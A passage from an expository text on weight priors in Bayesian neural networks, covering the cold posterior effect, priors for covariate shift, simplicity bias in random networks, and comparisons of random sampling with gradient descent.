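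In fully connected networks, two heavy-tailed priors, the Laplace and Student's t, gave lower error and better log scores than the Gaussian on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. The only exception was Student's t on MNIST at low temperatures. With the heavy-tailed priors, the cold posterior effect disappeared or reversed, and a temperature of about 1 was best. Only the prior had changed, so this is good evidence that the Gaussian prior caused the effect in these networks. But the networks with heavy-tailed priors predicted probabilities that matched their accuracy less well on MNIST, and they were worse at recognizing unfamiliar images on Fashion-MNIST.

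Convolutional networks gave a different result, even though their trained weights were heavy-tailed too. At T = 1 all the priors performed about equally well. Cooling improved the networks with Gaussian priors and harmed those with heavy-tailed priors. So the heavy-tailed priors again removed the cold posterior effect, but this time their networks predicted worse than the cooled Gaussian ones.

The correlated prior performed better than the independent Gaussian in convolutional networks, with the largest gain in ResNet-20 at low temperatures. It slightly increased the cold posterior effect because it helped cold posteriors more than the posterior at T = 1.

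| Network | Best kind of prior | Cold posterior effect with that prior |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | heavy-tailed | gone or reversed |
| Small convolutional | correlated Gaussian | largely unchanged |
| ResNet-20 | correlated Gaussian | slightly larger |

Researchers had hoped to use the cold posterior effect to judge priors, because if a bad prior causes the effect, a better prior should shrink it. Better priors did shrink it in fully connected networks. But in small convolutional networks, a prior that removed the effect made predictions worse, and in ResNet-20, a prior that improved predictions made the effect larger. The size of the effect is therefore not a reliable measure of how good a prior is.

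The split also means that whether a prior on weights is well specified depends on the architecture. Fortuin and colleagues do not expect any single prior to work best everywhere, and heavy tails gave them little or no benefit on a set of small regression tasks. They conclude that a misspecified prior can cause the cold posterior effect in fully connected networks, but they leave the cause open for ResNets. With ResNets, as in the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10, the effect almost vanished without data augmentation, but they could not rule out that an untested prior would both improve predictions and remove the effect.

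Heavy tails may also be useful in the likelihood. *Rethinking Likelihood distributions* (2026) found that, for Bayesian neural networks with approximate posteriors, a Student's t likelihood generally performed best across datasets. This likelihood allows for occasional large errors in the data.

### Two inputs that always agree

The shape of the prior can affect which inputs a network relies on. In the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, if x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 10, a model that divides the weight equally, (5, 5), fits the training data as well as one that puts it all on x₁, (10, 0).

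A Gaussian prior with variance 1 gives the equal division e^25 times the density of the one-sided model. A Laplace prior gives both the same density because it depends only on |w₁| + |w₂|. A Student's t prior with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, favors the one-sided model by about 6 to 1. If x₁ and x₂ later differ, the two models will make different predictions. Someone who switched from a Gaussian to a heavier-tailed prior to improve a test score would also change the prior's preference between the models, perhaps without knowing it.

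Arnstad and colleagues introduce such a preference deliberately. Their prior gives each unit a budget of variance and divides it at random among the unit's incoming weights:

w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λ_j² ξ_jk), where the shares ξ_jk of unit j sum to 1

Here τ sets the scale for the whole layer and λ_j for the unit. Another parameter controls how unevenly the budget is divided among inputs, and when it is small, a few inputs get most of it. The resulting networks relied on far fewer weights and still predicted competitively. The advantages were clearest on moderately small datasets with correlated inputs, where the data least constrain which inputs the network uses.

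Another approach starts with the functions. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, argue that independent Gaussian weights rarely amount to a meaningful constraint on what a network computes. They first choose a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose smoothness and typical size are easy to specify. Then they give the weights w the density

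p(w) ∝ exp(−½ ⟨f_w, S⁻¹ f_w⟩)

where f_w is the function the network computes and S describes how the process's values at different inputs vary together. The term in angle brackets is large for functions that are improbable under the process, so weights that produce them get little density. The match is only approximate. This is still a density on weights, so a function that many settings of the weights produce collects more total probability than one that few produce. In a test case, random networks drawn from the prior behaved much like the chosen process, and the numerical evidence pointed to a closer match in wider networks.

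### Priors for game-playing agents

In reinforcement learning, a prior can also affect what data the agent sees. To explore, an agent in *Priors Matter* draws one network from the posterior and acts for a while as if that network's reward estimates were correct. A different prior produces different draws, so the agent encounters different situations and trains on different data.

The study used the same method as Fortuin and colleagues. Agents trained on 18 simple environments had heavy-tailed weights in the hidden layer that the researchers examined, and a Laplace distribution fit them much better than a Gaussian. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised average scores on four small arcade games at T = 1, even though the other settings had been tuned for the Gaussian.

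A learned prior did better still. For each layer, the researchers fitted a flexible 11-parameter distribution to the weights of agents trained on other environments. On three of the four games, this prior almost closed the gap between T = 1 and T = 0, the limit in which the agent uses only the most probable weights. The gain shows that something about good weights carries over between games. The gain may not come entirely from the shape of the distribution, because the researchers matched the scale of the Laplace prior, but not that of the learned prior, to the Gaussian's.

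At T = 0, the setting closest to ordinary training with weight decay, changing the prior had little effect on scores. The shape of the prior may therefore matter less for the skill of ordinarily trained agents than for that of Bayesian ones.

The researchers also changed the likelihood, which describes the errors in the agent's reward estimates. Statistical tests rejected the usual Gaussian in every environment examined, so they fitted a likelihood to the errors of an already trained agent and combined it with the learned prior. The agent could no longer learn one game. On the other three, T = 1 now beat T = 0, so the cold posterior effect was gone, but scores were much lower than with the learned prior alone. The effect had also disappeared in the convolutional networks without any improvement in performance.

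### What a prior does to surplus weights

Large networks have many more weights than they need. Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, studied how a Gaussian prior affects the surplus. Their simplest example extends the line y = abx from one pair of weights to M pairs:

y = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_M b_M) x

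Suppose there are 100 pairs of weights, every weight has a standard normal prior, and the data show that the slope is 1. Each weight's posterior still has mean 0 and variance very close to 1, almost the same as its prior. The data show up only in the covariance between the two weights in each pair, which is now 0.01, and the 100 covariances add up to the slope. Someone who looked at the weights one at a time would therefore conclude that the network had learned almost nothing.

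Kobialka and colleagues call this resemblance prior conformity and show that it holds more generally. If the posterior near a good solution is approximated by a Gaussian, its variance equals the prior's along any direction in weight space that leaves the outputs on the training inputs unchanged. In sampling runs with up to 10 million samples, weights in the middle layers of larger networks closely followed the prior, while those in the first and last layers often did not. The weights were still substantially correlated with one another, so the data had influenced them. These results help explain why Izmailov and colleagues found in their HMC study that training had barely narrowed the distributions of most individual weights.

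The same example shows that a Gaussian prior can favor different functions depending on whether one uses it for weight decay or for Bayesian averaging. The smallest possible sum of squared weights for slope s is 2|s| for any number of pairs, so the best weights for slope 0 always have about 2.7 times the prior density of the best weights for slope 1. But the function prior, which Bayesian averaging uses, changes with width. With 100 pairs, the variance of the slope grows from 1 to 100, and the 8 to 1 odds for slopes near 0 over slopes near 1 become almost exactly even. Engineers often limit this growth by shrinking the variance of each weight in wide layers, but then the function prior depends on the scaling rule they choose.

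Some changes to the weights, such as doubling a and halving b, leave the network's output the same on every input, so it doesn't matter which of the resulting weights the prior favors. Other changes leave the output the same only on the training inputs. When weights differ in this second way, the prior's choice between them determines what the network does on new inputs.

### Pixels that are dark in every training image

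The HMC networks that beat SGD on ordinary photographs did badly on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to directions of this kind. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for each input stays the same. When CIFAR-10 photographs were heavily pixelated, the Bayesian ResNet-20 got 44% right and a network trained by SGD with weight decay got 69%.

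The simplest case is a pixel that never lights up. In MNIST, the corners of every image are black, so those pixels always have the value 0. A unit in the first layer of a fully connected network computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_m x_m + b

and then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU. If pixel k is 0 in every training image, the term w_k x_k is always 0 and the likelihood doesn't depend on w_k. As long as the prior makes w_k independent of the other weights, its posterior is the same as its prior:

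p(w_k | D) = p(w_k)

Now suppose that 100 such pixels take the value 1 in a test image. They add 100 independent draws from the prior to z. If each weight has prior standard deviation α, their sum has variance 100α², which is noise with a standard deviation of 10α. Averaging over many sampled networks does not cancel this noise, because ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and keeps positive ones. A unit whose input would have been 0 now has an average output of about 4α. In a linear model the noise would cancel, and only the uncertainty of the prediction would grow.

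In ordinary training, by contrast, weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, and the weights of dark pixels approach zero because the data doesn't counteract the shrinkage. Without weight decay, SGD leaves these weights at their random initial values, because the gradient for w_k is proportional to the value of pixel k, which is 0.

| Procedure | Weight of a dark pixel after training | Noise when 100 dark pixels switch to 1 |
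|---|---|---|
| Bayesian posterior, prior standard deviation α | a random draw from the prior | 10α |
| SGD with weight decay | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| SGD alone, initial standard deviation s | its starting value | 10s |

All three procedures can produce networks that fit the training data equally well, and the difference in these weights affects the networks' outputs only when the corner pixels are nonzero.

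Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues confirmed that initialization affects SGD's robustness. They trained fully connected networks without weight decay, starting from weights drawn uniformly between −b and b, with b ranging from 0.001 to 1. Smaller starting weights gave better accuracy on most kinds of corruption. With the usual small starting weights, SGD was about as robust without weight decay as with it. SGD's robustness therefore depends partly on the scale of the starting weights, which engineers choose for other reasons.

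On clean MNIST digits, a fully connected Bayesian network was 98.2% accurate and an ordinary one trained with weight decay was 98.5% accurate, but the Bayesian network did much worse on corrupted images. With random noise added, its accuracy fell to 43.2%, compared with 70.6% for the ordinary network. On brightened images, its accuracy was 22.3%, compared with 50.6%. A cruder approximation to the posterior, which treats all weights as independent, reached 62.5% on noisy images and 68.9% on brightened ones. In this case, computing the posterior more accurately made predictions on the corrupted images worse.

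The argument extends beyond dark pixels to any weighted sum of the inputs that is constant across the training data. The corresponding combination of weights also keeps its prior distribution. When two pixels are always equal, for example, the data provide no information about the difference between their weights. The team tested this by adding noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The Bayesian network's accuracy dropped, while the ordinary network's stayed high. When the noise was along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two networks were about equally robust.

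A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere in the image, so no weight is tied to a particular dark corner, but a similar problem arises if some combination of pixels is constant across all the small patches the filter processes. It can also arise deeper in a network, when a hidden unit outputs zero on every training input. The data then provide no information about the unit's outgoing weights, so a new input that activates it sends an arbitrary signal to the next layer.

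Very small training sets also leave many directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, the Bayesian network was 53.4% accurate and the one with weight decay 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, their accuracies were about equal.

Heavy-tailed priors did not solve the problem. In a convolutional network on MNIST, a Laplace prior gave accuracy no better than guessing on brightened and foggy digits, while a group of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90%. This is not surprising, since an independent heavy-tailed prior also leaves the unused weights at random values and only changes their distribution. Cooling shrinks these values. At T = 0.01, the noise from 100 pixels falls from 10α to α. Cooling improved accuracy on some kinds of noise but reduced it on brightened and striped digits, with no significant improvement on average.

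### Priors built from the training inputs

A more direct remedy is to give little variance to weights that the training data cannot determine. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues proposed a prior for the first layer called EmpCov:

w ~ N(0, aΣ + εI)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, ε is a small constant, and I is the identity matrix, so εI adds the same small variance in every direction. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to Σ, so its weight gets variance ε and stays close to zero. A weight along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot gets a wide prior. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

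It considerably improved the robustness of fully connected networks on MNIST and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, making them competitive with groups of ordinary networks. Results were more mixed for convolutional networks on MNIST, where accuracy rose from 32.7% to 58.3% with one kind of random noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% with another, but barely changed on brightened or foggy digits and fell slightly on striped ones.

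Brightness needs a different fix because brightening an image adds a constant c to every pixel, which changes a filter's response by c times the sum of the filter's weights. Adding a penalty on that sum to the Gaussian prior greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits, but did not help with random noise.

That penalty and the correlated prior of Fortuin and colleagues have opposite effects on the sum of a filter's weights. Correlating the weights raises the variance of this sum from 9 to 25, which should make the filter more sensitive to brightness. Yet each prior improved results on the test its designers used. Whether a preference for filters with large sums counts as a misspecification depends on which images the network will process.

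Setting unused weights to zero also assumes that anything constant in training is irrelevant. That is reasonable for the corner pixels in images of digits, but not for a warning light that happened to stay off while the data were collected. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, prefer the network to become less certain when such an input changes. Their prior depends on the new input as well as on the training inputs. With two possible labels, each of these inputs multiplies the prior density of the weights by p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to one of the labels. The factor is 0.25 when the network gives both labels equal probability and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure of one. On training inputs, the known labels counteract this pull toward uncertainty, but the new input has no label to counteract it directly.

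Slavutsky and Blei report that their method is more accurate and better calibrated under covariate shift than existing methods. The method needs an estimate of what new inputs will look like, which it gets by drawing small random samples from the training set. The makeup of each sample differs by chance from that of the whole set. Such samples can exaggerate variation already in the data, but they cannot vary a feature that has the same value in every training example.

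EmpCov also fails when the misleading feature does vary in training. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested this on a version of MNIST in which ten pixels perfectly indicated the digit in the training images but not in the test images. Replacing the Gaussian prior with EmpCov lowered a fully connected Bayesian network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0% and left a convolutional one's at about 64%. The ten pixels varied greatly during training, so EmpCov gave their weights a wide prior. The covariance of the inputs contains no information about which pixels will still predict the label at test time.

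## Random networks and simple Boolean functions

Researchers usually have to infer a large network's function prior from the predictions it leads to, but they can measure a very small network's prior directly by drawing random weights many times and counting how often each function appears. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured the prior this way in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, using the seven-digit task that Mingard and colleagues used in their 2025 study.

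A Boolean function turns binary digits into a binary answer. Seven digits allow 2^7 = 128 inputs, so a string of 128 answers specifies a function completely, and there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, which was enough to express almost all of them.

### How often each function appears

If all the functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. The largest experiment made 10 billion random draws, so the chance of seeing any function twice would have been about 1 in 7 × 10^18.

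In fact, some functions came up over and over. Valle Pérez and colleagues ranked the functions by how often they appeared and found that the frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. For the function of rank r,

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r)

This formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1% and the thousandth about 0.001%. It has no adjustable constants. If it holds for all 2^128 functions, the top 2^64, or about one in every 2 × 10^19, together have half of the total probability. Most of the range of prior probabilities mentioned earlier comes from extrapolating the formula, because 10 billion draws are too few to measure probabilities much below one in 10 billion.

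Drawing the weights from Gaussian or uniform distributions of several widths gave nearly the same curve, so this network's strong preference for some functions over others came mainly from its architecture.

### The simplicity bound

The functions that came up most often were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe the pattern with an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints f's 128 answers. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

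No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string, so the researchers used a stand-in based on Lempel-Ziv compression. The algorithm reads a string from one end and cuts it into "words", each the shortest stretch that has not appeared before. A regular string repeats itself, so it produces few words. The complexity score is the average number of words from forward and backward readings, multiplied by log₂ 128 = 7, so a score of 84 means an average of 12 words. Constant strings get a score of 7 by definition. The results were similar with other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and how often flipping one input digit changes the answer.

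In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) originally derived the bound for a broad class of systems that turn inputs into outputs, rather than for neural networks specifically. Researchers have since observed the pattern in systems including protein structures, RNA shapes and models of financial markets, according to *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025).

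Functions that random weights are likely to produce should be simple. Suppose random weights produce some function with probability 1/1,000. At most 1,000 functions can be that probable. Given a description of the network, a program could work out every function's probability, list the functions from most to least probable, and pick out this one by its place in the list. Naming a place among the first 1,000 takes about ten bits, so the function can be described in about ten bits plus the fixed number needed to describe the network.

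The bound's fixed overhead is negligible only for functions whose own complexity is much greater. A program that simulates a network could easily take more than 128 bits, which is enough to write out any of these functions in full. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* that the rigorous proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex functions. Theorists don't fully understand why the bound works so well for small systems and for computable substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity.

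The bound implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. It does not imply that a network has any bias. No 128-bit string has a complexity much above 128, so a network that produced every function with probability 2^−128 would also satisfy the bound.

A simple function can still be improbable. For example, a network without hidden layers cannot compute the very simple function "exactly one of these two digits is 1", so that function has zero probability in such a network. However, in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020) found that outputs whose probability falls far below the bound have little probability in total, because they come from unusually simple inputs, which are rare.

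### An exact result for the perceptron

The 2019 paper by Mingard and colleagues proves that a bias exists in the simplest network, the perceptron. A perceptron multiplies each input digit by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Many perceptrons also add a constant, called a threshold or bias term, to the sum, but the theorem is about those that don't.

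Let n be the number of digits and t the number of inputs for which the perceptron answers 1. Suppose that flipping the sign of any weight leaves the probability of the weights unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian centered on zero. Then every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has probability 2^−n. t cannot be 2^n because the all-zeros input always gives a sum of zero.

To prove this, Mingard and colleagues draw the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. All 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely. The main step is to show that, whatever the sizes, each pattern of signs gives a different value of t. Here is the case of two digits, with weights of size 2 and 1:

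| Weights | Sums for inputs 00, 01, 10, 11 | Inputs answered 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 2, −1 | 0, −1, 2, 1 | 2 |
| −2, 1 | 0, 1, −2, −1 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | 0, −1, −2, −3 | 0 |

With seven digits, each count from 0 to 127 has probability 1/128. Only the constant function that always answers 0 has a count of 0, so its probability is 1/128. If all Boolean functions were equally likely, its probability would be 1/2^128, about 3 × 10^36 times smaller. We can check the 1/128 directly, since the perceptron always answers 0 when all seven weights are negative, which has probability (1/2)^7.

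Seven functions output 1 for exactly one input, and by symmetry each has probability 1/896, a seventh of 1/128. Many more functions output 1 for about half the inputs, but the total probability for each count is still 1/128, so on average each of these functions is far less probable. Their probabilities vary, though. Among the functions that output 1 for exactly 64 inputs, the seven most common each copy one of the input digits.

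The theorem holds for Gaussian weights of any width, and for uniform weights. Changing the width of the Gaussian therefore won't remove the perceptron's built-in preference for lopsided functions, which give nearly all inputs the same answer. The shape of the weight distribution matters more among functions with the same t, where uniform weights favored simple functions less than Gaussian weights did.

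Mingard and colleagues also proved that, in very wide networks without threshold terms, adding ReLU layers never weakens the average bias toward lopsided functions and usually strengthens it. In their experiments with many layers, nearly every random network produced the same output for all inputs. Wenzel and colleagues' random ResNet-20 networks similarly put almost every photograph into the same few classes.

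The encoding of the input can also matter. If the digits are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, every input has an opposite, and the perceptron's sums for the two differ only in sign. It therefore outputs 1 for exactly half of the inputs, whatever its weights. The probability of the constant function falls from 1/128 to zero, although the weight prior and the task are the same. The preference for lopsided functions returns quickly as layers are added.

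### Ordered and chaotic networks

Random networks favor simple functions, and trained networks generalize well on many real tasks, but these two facts could have separate causes. Testing whether the bias toward simple functions helps networks generalize requires varying its strength. Widening the Gaussian from which the weights are drawn changes the strength of the bias in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks, so Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks in their 2025 study.

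The networks had ten layers of 40 units. When the weights are drawn from a narrow distribution, such a network is in an ordered regime, where the signals from two similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. A wide distribution puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. The main comparison was between weight standard deviations of 1 and 8.

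The researchers trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starting points, until the networks made no training errors. They then tested the networks on the other 64. The ordered networks made far fewer mistakes when the target function was simple, but both kinds did badly when it was very complex. The ordered networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the chaotic ones usually learned a more complex one.

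The chaotic networks did worse even though they also had a strong bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function in these networks. But the average function's probability was only 3 × 10^−39, so even the simplest functions had a probability of about 3 × 10^−14.

Complex functions are also far more numerous, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Suppose that each function's probability is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α measures the strength of the bias. The total probability of all functions with complexity K is then proportional to

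2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1 − α)K)

If α = 1, the number of functions grows with complexity as fast as the probability of each one shrinks, so every level of complexity is equally likely. The ordered networks came close to this. If α = 0.8, a function of complexity 20 is 2^64 times as probable as one of complexity 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are 2^16, or 65,536, times as probable. A prior can therefore strongly favor each simple function over each complex one and still usually produce a complex function. The same arithmetic applies when many policies pursue the same goal.

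In another experiment, the researchers trained on 100 inputs and discarded every learned function whose complexity was above a cap. Error was lowest when the cap equaled the complexity of the target. As they raised the cap above that level, a learner that chose at random among the functions that fit the data made steadily more errors. The ordered networks hardly got worse, because their bias already kept them away from the complex functions that the higher cap allowed.

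The width of the Gaussian also determines where training starts, so wide weights might simply make SGD work badly. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without any training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For an error rate of 10% and 64 examples, that is about 0.1%. They multiplied this likelihood by the measured prior to predict how complex the learned functions would be. Networks trained with a variant of SGD roughly matched the predictions for both narrow and wide weights, so the prior explains much of the difference between them.

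The evidence from images is less direct because the networks were too large for the researchers to calculate the likelihoods. They argue instead from the similarity to the seven-digit case. In fully connected tanh networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider weights and more layers led to more test errors. On MNIST, wider weights also made random networks more likely to compute complex functions.

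The ordered networks did better only because some of the targets were simple. An ordered network, a chaotic network and a random guesser do equally well on new inputs when averaged over all possible targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues confirmed that their network did no better than guessing on random targets. Whether a simplicity bias makes a prior well specified therefore depends on the task.

### Simple in which language?

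Any measure of simplicity depends on how functions are described. The Lempel-Ziv score is computed from the string of a function's outputs, listed in the numerical order of the inputs. A function that copies the last digit of its input gives the string 010101…, which compresses well. If we list the inputs in a scrambled order, the same function gives an irregular string that hardly compresses, although the function's probability in random networks is unchanged. Valle Pérez and colleagues reply that the order makes little difference as long as it is itself simple, but this assumes we can already judge which orders are simple.

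In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) raises this objection against the 2025 study in particular. Kolmogorov complexity seems to avoid the problem because of the invariance theorem. One can write an interpreter for any programming language in any other general-purpose language, so switching languages changes the complexity of every string by at most a constant, the length of the interpreter. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but for a particular string, the choice of language can make the difference as large as one likes. For example, a language could have a one-bit command that prints a particular irregular string of 128 digits.

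Sterkenburg also notes that every probability distribution corresponds to some measure of simplicity. If we give each function a code of length log₂(1/P(f)), the most probable functions have the shortest codes. By that standard, every possible learner has a simplicity bias, so saying that neural networks have one is uninformative.

The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers measured simplicity with a version of a compression algorithm published in 1976, rather than with the network's own probabilities. Several other measures gave similar results, so the correlation between simplicity and probability is a real finding. Sterkenburg accepts that it is interesting and possibly significant, but objects to treating this bias as an approximation to a universal preference for simplicity.

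The best-known candidate for a universal preference is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that predicts by averaging over all possible programs, giving more weight to shorter ones. Mingard and colleagues suggest exploring its connection to deep learning. Sterkenburg doubts that this will explain much, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of programming language. Sterkenburg thinks it would be more useful to ask which kinds of data suit networks' particular bias.

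*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) takes the opposite view. Its example is an unknown function that maps the numbers 0 to 18 to the same range. We observe that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. 19^16 functions fit these observations, and equal numbers of them send 0 to each possible value. Most people would guess f(x) = x, but the remainder of x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) after division by 19 fits just as well and sends 0 to 9.

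Past experience can't justify the guess on its own. Predicting the next function from those we have already seen is another learning problem, and again equally many possibilities support each answer. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that every successful learner must start with a preference that does not come from data. They argue that a preference for short programs is the only known one general enough to explain modern AI systems.

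They agree that program length depends on the language, so they measure it relative to an "information vantage point", meaning everything the predictor already has access to. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who owns a copy needs only a short description of where to find it. They prove that no method can predict much better than Solomonoff induction with this access unless the method's code contains extra information about the data.

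This guarantee is strong, but it applies to an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the evidence that AI systems resemble this predictor is preliminary, and that it is unknown whether the bias in weight space extends to all short programs. Even if it does, what is simple for a trained network would depend on its architecture and perhaps on how its inputs are written, so someone would still have to study the network to find out.

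Both sides agree that some preference among functions must come before the data, and neither offers a ranking of functions that is the same in every language. This matters when two goals fit the training data equally well. A goal whose description is 20 bits shorter in English or Python may still have a longer description in the terms natural to a particular network. A claim that training favors the simpler goal therefore needs evidence about which goal is simpler for that network.

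### Simple functions and intended ones

A function that is simple to a person can be complex by the measures in these experiments. Parity, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd, takes one sentence to define. But flipping any digit changes the output, so parity is as sensitive to its input as a function can be. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured formula size by writing each function as a list of the digit patterns for which it outputs 1. For parity with seven digits, that list has 64 patterns, and no simplification can shorten it.

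A simple function may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that hard problems are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a very simple solution seems to work, even on held-out test data, it is probably relying on a superficial feature that won't be reliable elsewhere. An extreme case is the student who always ticks A, which isn't what the examiner wanted. That rule is a constant function, the kind that random networks compute most often.

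We can use the perceptron theorem to calculate the size of such a preference. Suppose an alarm should sound for exactly one of the 128 possible inputs, the one in which only the fourth digit is 1, and that this input is missing from the training data. The other 127 inputs are all in the training data with the answer 0. Only two functions fit them, the intended one and a silent one that never sounds the alarm. A uniform prior over all functions would make these two equally likely. Under the perceptron's prior, the intended function has probability 1/896 and the silent function 1/128, so the silent function is seven times as likely.

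## Random sampling compared with gradient descent

Among random perceptrons that fit the other 127 examples, seven in eight output 0 on the missing alarm input. If we instead train a perceptron by gradient descent with the usual logistic loss, every step lowers the weights because every training answer is 0. The fourth weight eventually becomes negative whatever its starting value, so with enough training every run ends with the silent function, which always outputs 0. The prior and gradient descent favor the same function here, but the prior's odds of 7 to 1 don't predict how often training produces it.

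According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent differs little from random sampling, and training finds solutions roughly in proportion to the share of weight space they occupy. Researchers use the name for two claims. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) uses it for a claim about weight space alone, that among weights that make no training errors, those that generalize well take up a large volume. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025), it means that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of different regions are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces. An argument that a prior on weights selects among goals needs the second claim, because even if the first is true, gradient descent could consistently end up in regions that take up little volume.

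### Function by function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested the claim about training by comparing the probabilities of individual functions. They used two-class tasks and identified each function by the labels it gives to a fixed set of test examples. For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and 1 million networks from random starting weights, usually stopping each one as soon as it made no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. They compared these frequencies with the Bayesian posterior, which is the function prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. They calculated the posterior by replacing the networks with a Gaussian process, which matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

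The probabilities under random sampling and under SGD agreed well across several architectures and across datasets of digits, clothing images, film reviews and ionosphere measurements. Among functions with no training errors, posterior probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found functions near the top of that range. The optimizer and batch size had smaller but measurable effects. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalize mainly because of the function prior, not SGD.

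Even when two methods agree on such a wide scale and both avoid nearly all the bad solutions, they can disagree by a factor of ten about the relative probability of two good ones, which is enough to reverse a preference of 7 to 1. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, also object that practical networks are not infinitely wide, so the approximation may not apply to them.

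### Guess-and-check

Sampling real networks avoids the approximation. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called guess-and-check. The method draws every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, tests whether the network classifies all the training examples correctly, and starts again if it doesn't. It uses no gradients, so it cannot have any bias that comes from following them.

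Random sampling is extremely slow. Labeling 32 examples from two classes correctly by flipping a coin would take 2^32 attempts on average, or about 4.3 billion. Chiang and colleagues therefore trained on only 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, which was flexible enough that it could fit the training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Even so, the randomly sampled networks that fit the training data generalized about as well as those trained with SGD when their losses were similar.

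Chiang and colleagues rescaled each network's weights before measuring its loss, because multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a large number can bring its loss close to zero without changing any classification. They then compared networks only within narrow ranges of loss. In slides for a talk, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledge that SGD would do much better if networks weren't compared at similar loss, because most random solutions have higher losses. But if SGD tends to find low-loss solutions that random sampling rarely finds, that tendency is part of SGD's bias, and the comparison leaves it out.

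Peleg and Hein found a second problem, which was that the earlier study's large starting weights reduced SGD's test accuracy. They produced 2,000 networks with each method, using 16 training images of zeros and sevens. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the earlier study, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. With Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales the starting weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The larger starting weights had produced such large outputs that the loss was almost zero as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. The gradients then nearly vanished, and SGD stopped improving the network.

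Guess-and-check did about equally well with both starting distributions of weights, but SGD's accuracy differed by almost 13 points between them. In these networks, shrinking all of a layer's weights by the same factor doesn't change any classification, so both distributions give the same function prior. This is strong evidence that training does not simply reproduce the function prior, because SGD's results changed while the prior and the data stayed the same.

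Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess-and-check. These networks made no training errors, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. Better solutions therefore existed but occupied only a small part of the solution space.

Making the layers wider helped SGD in every setting but left guess-and-check about the same, which suggests that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same. Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from depth to the architecture, though only for training sets as small as theirs.

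### Counting networks by accuracy

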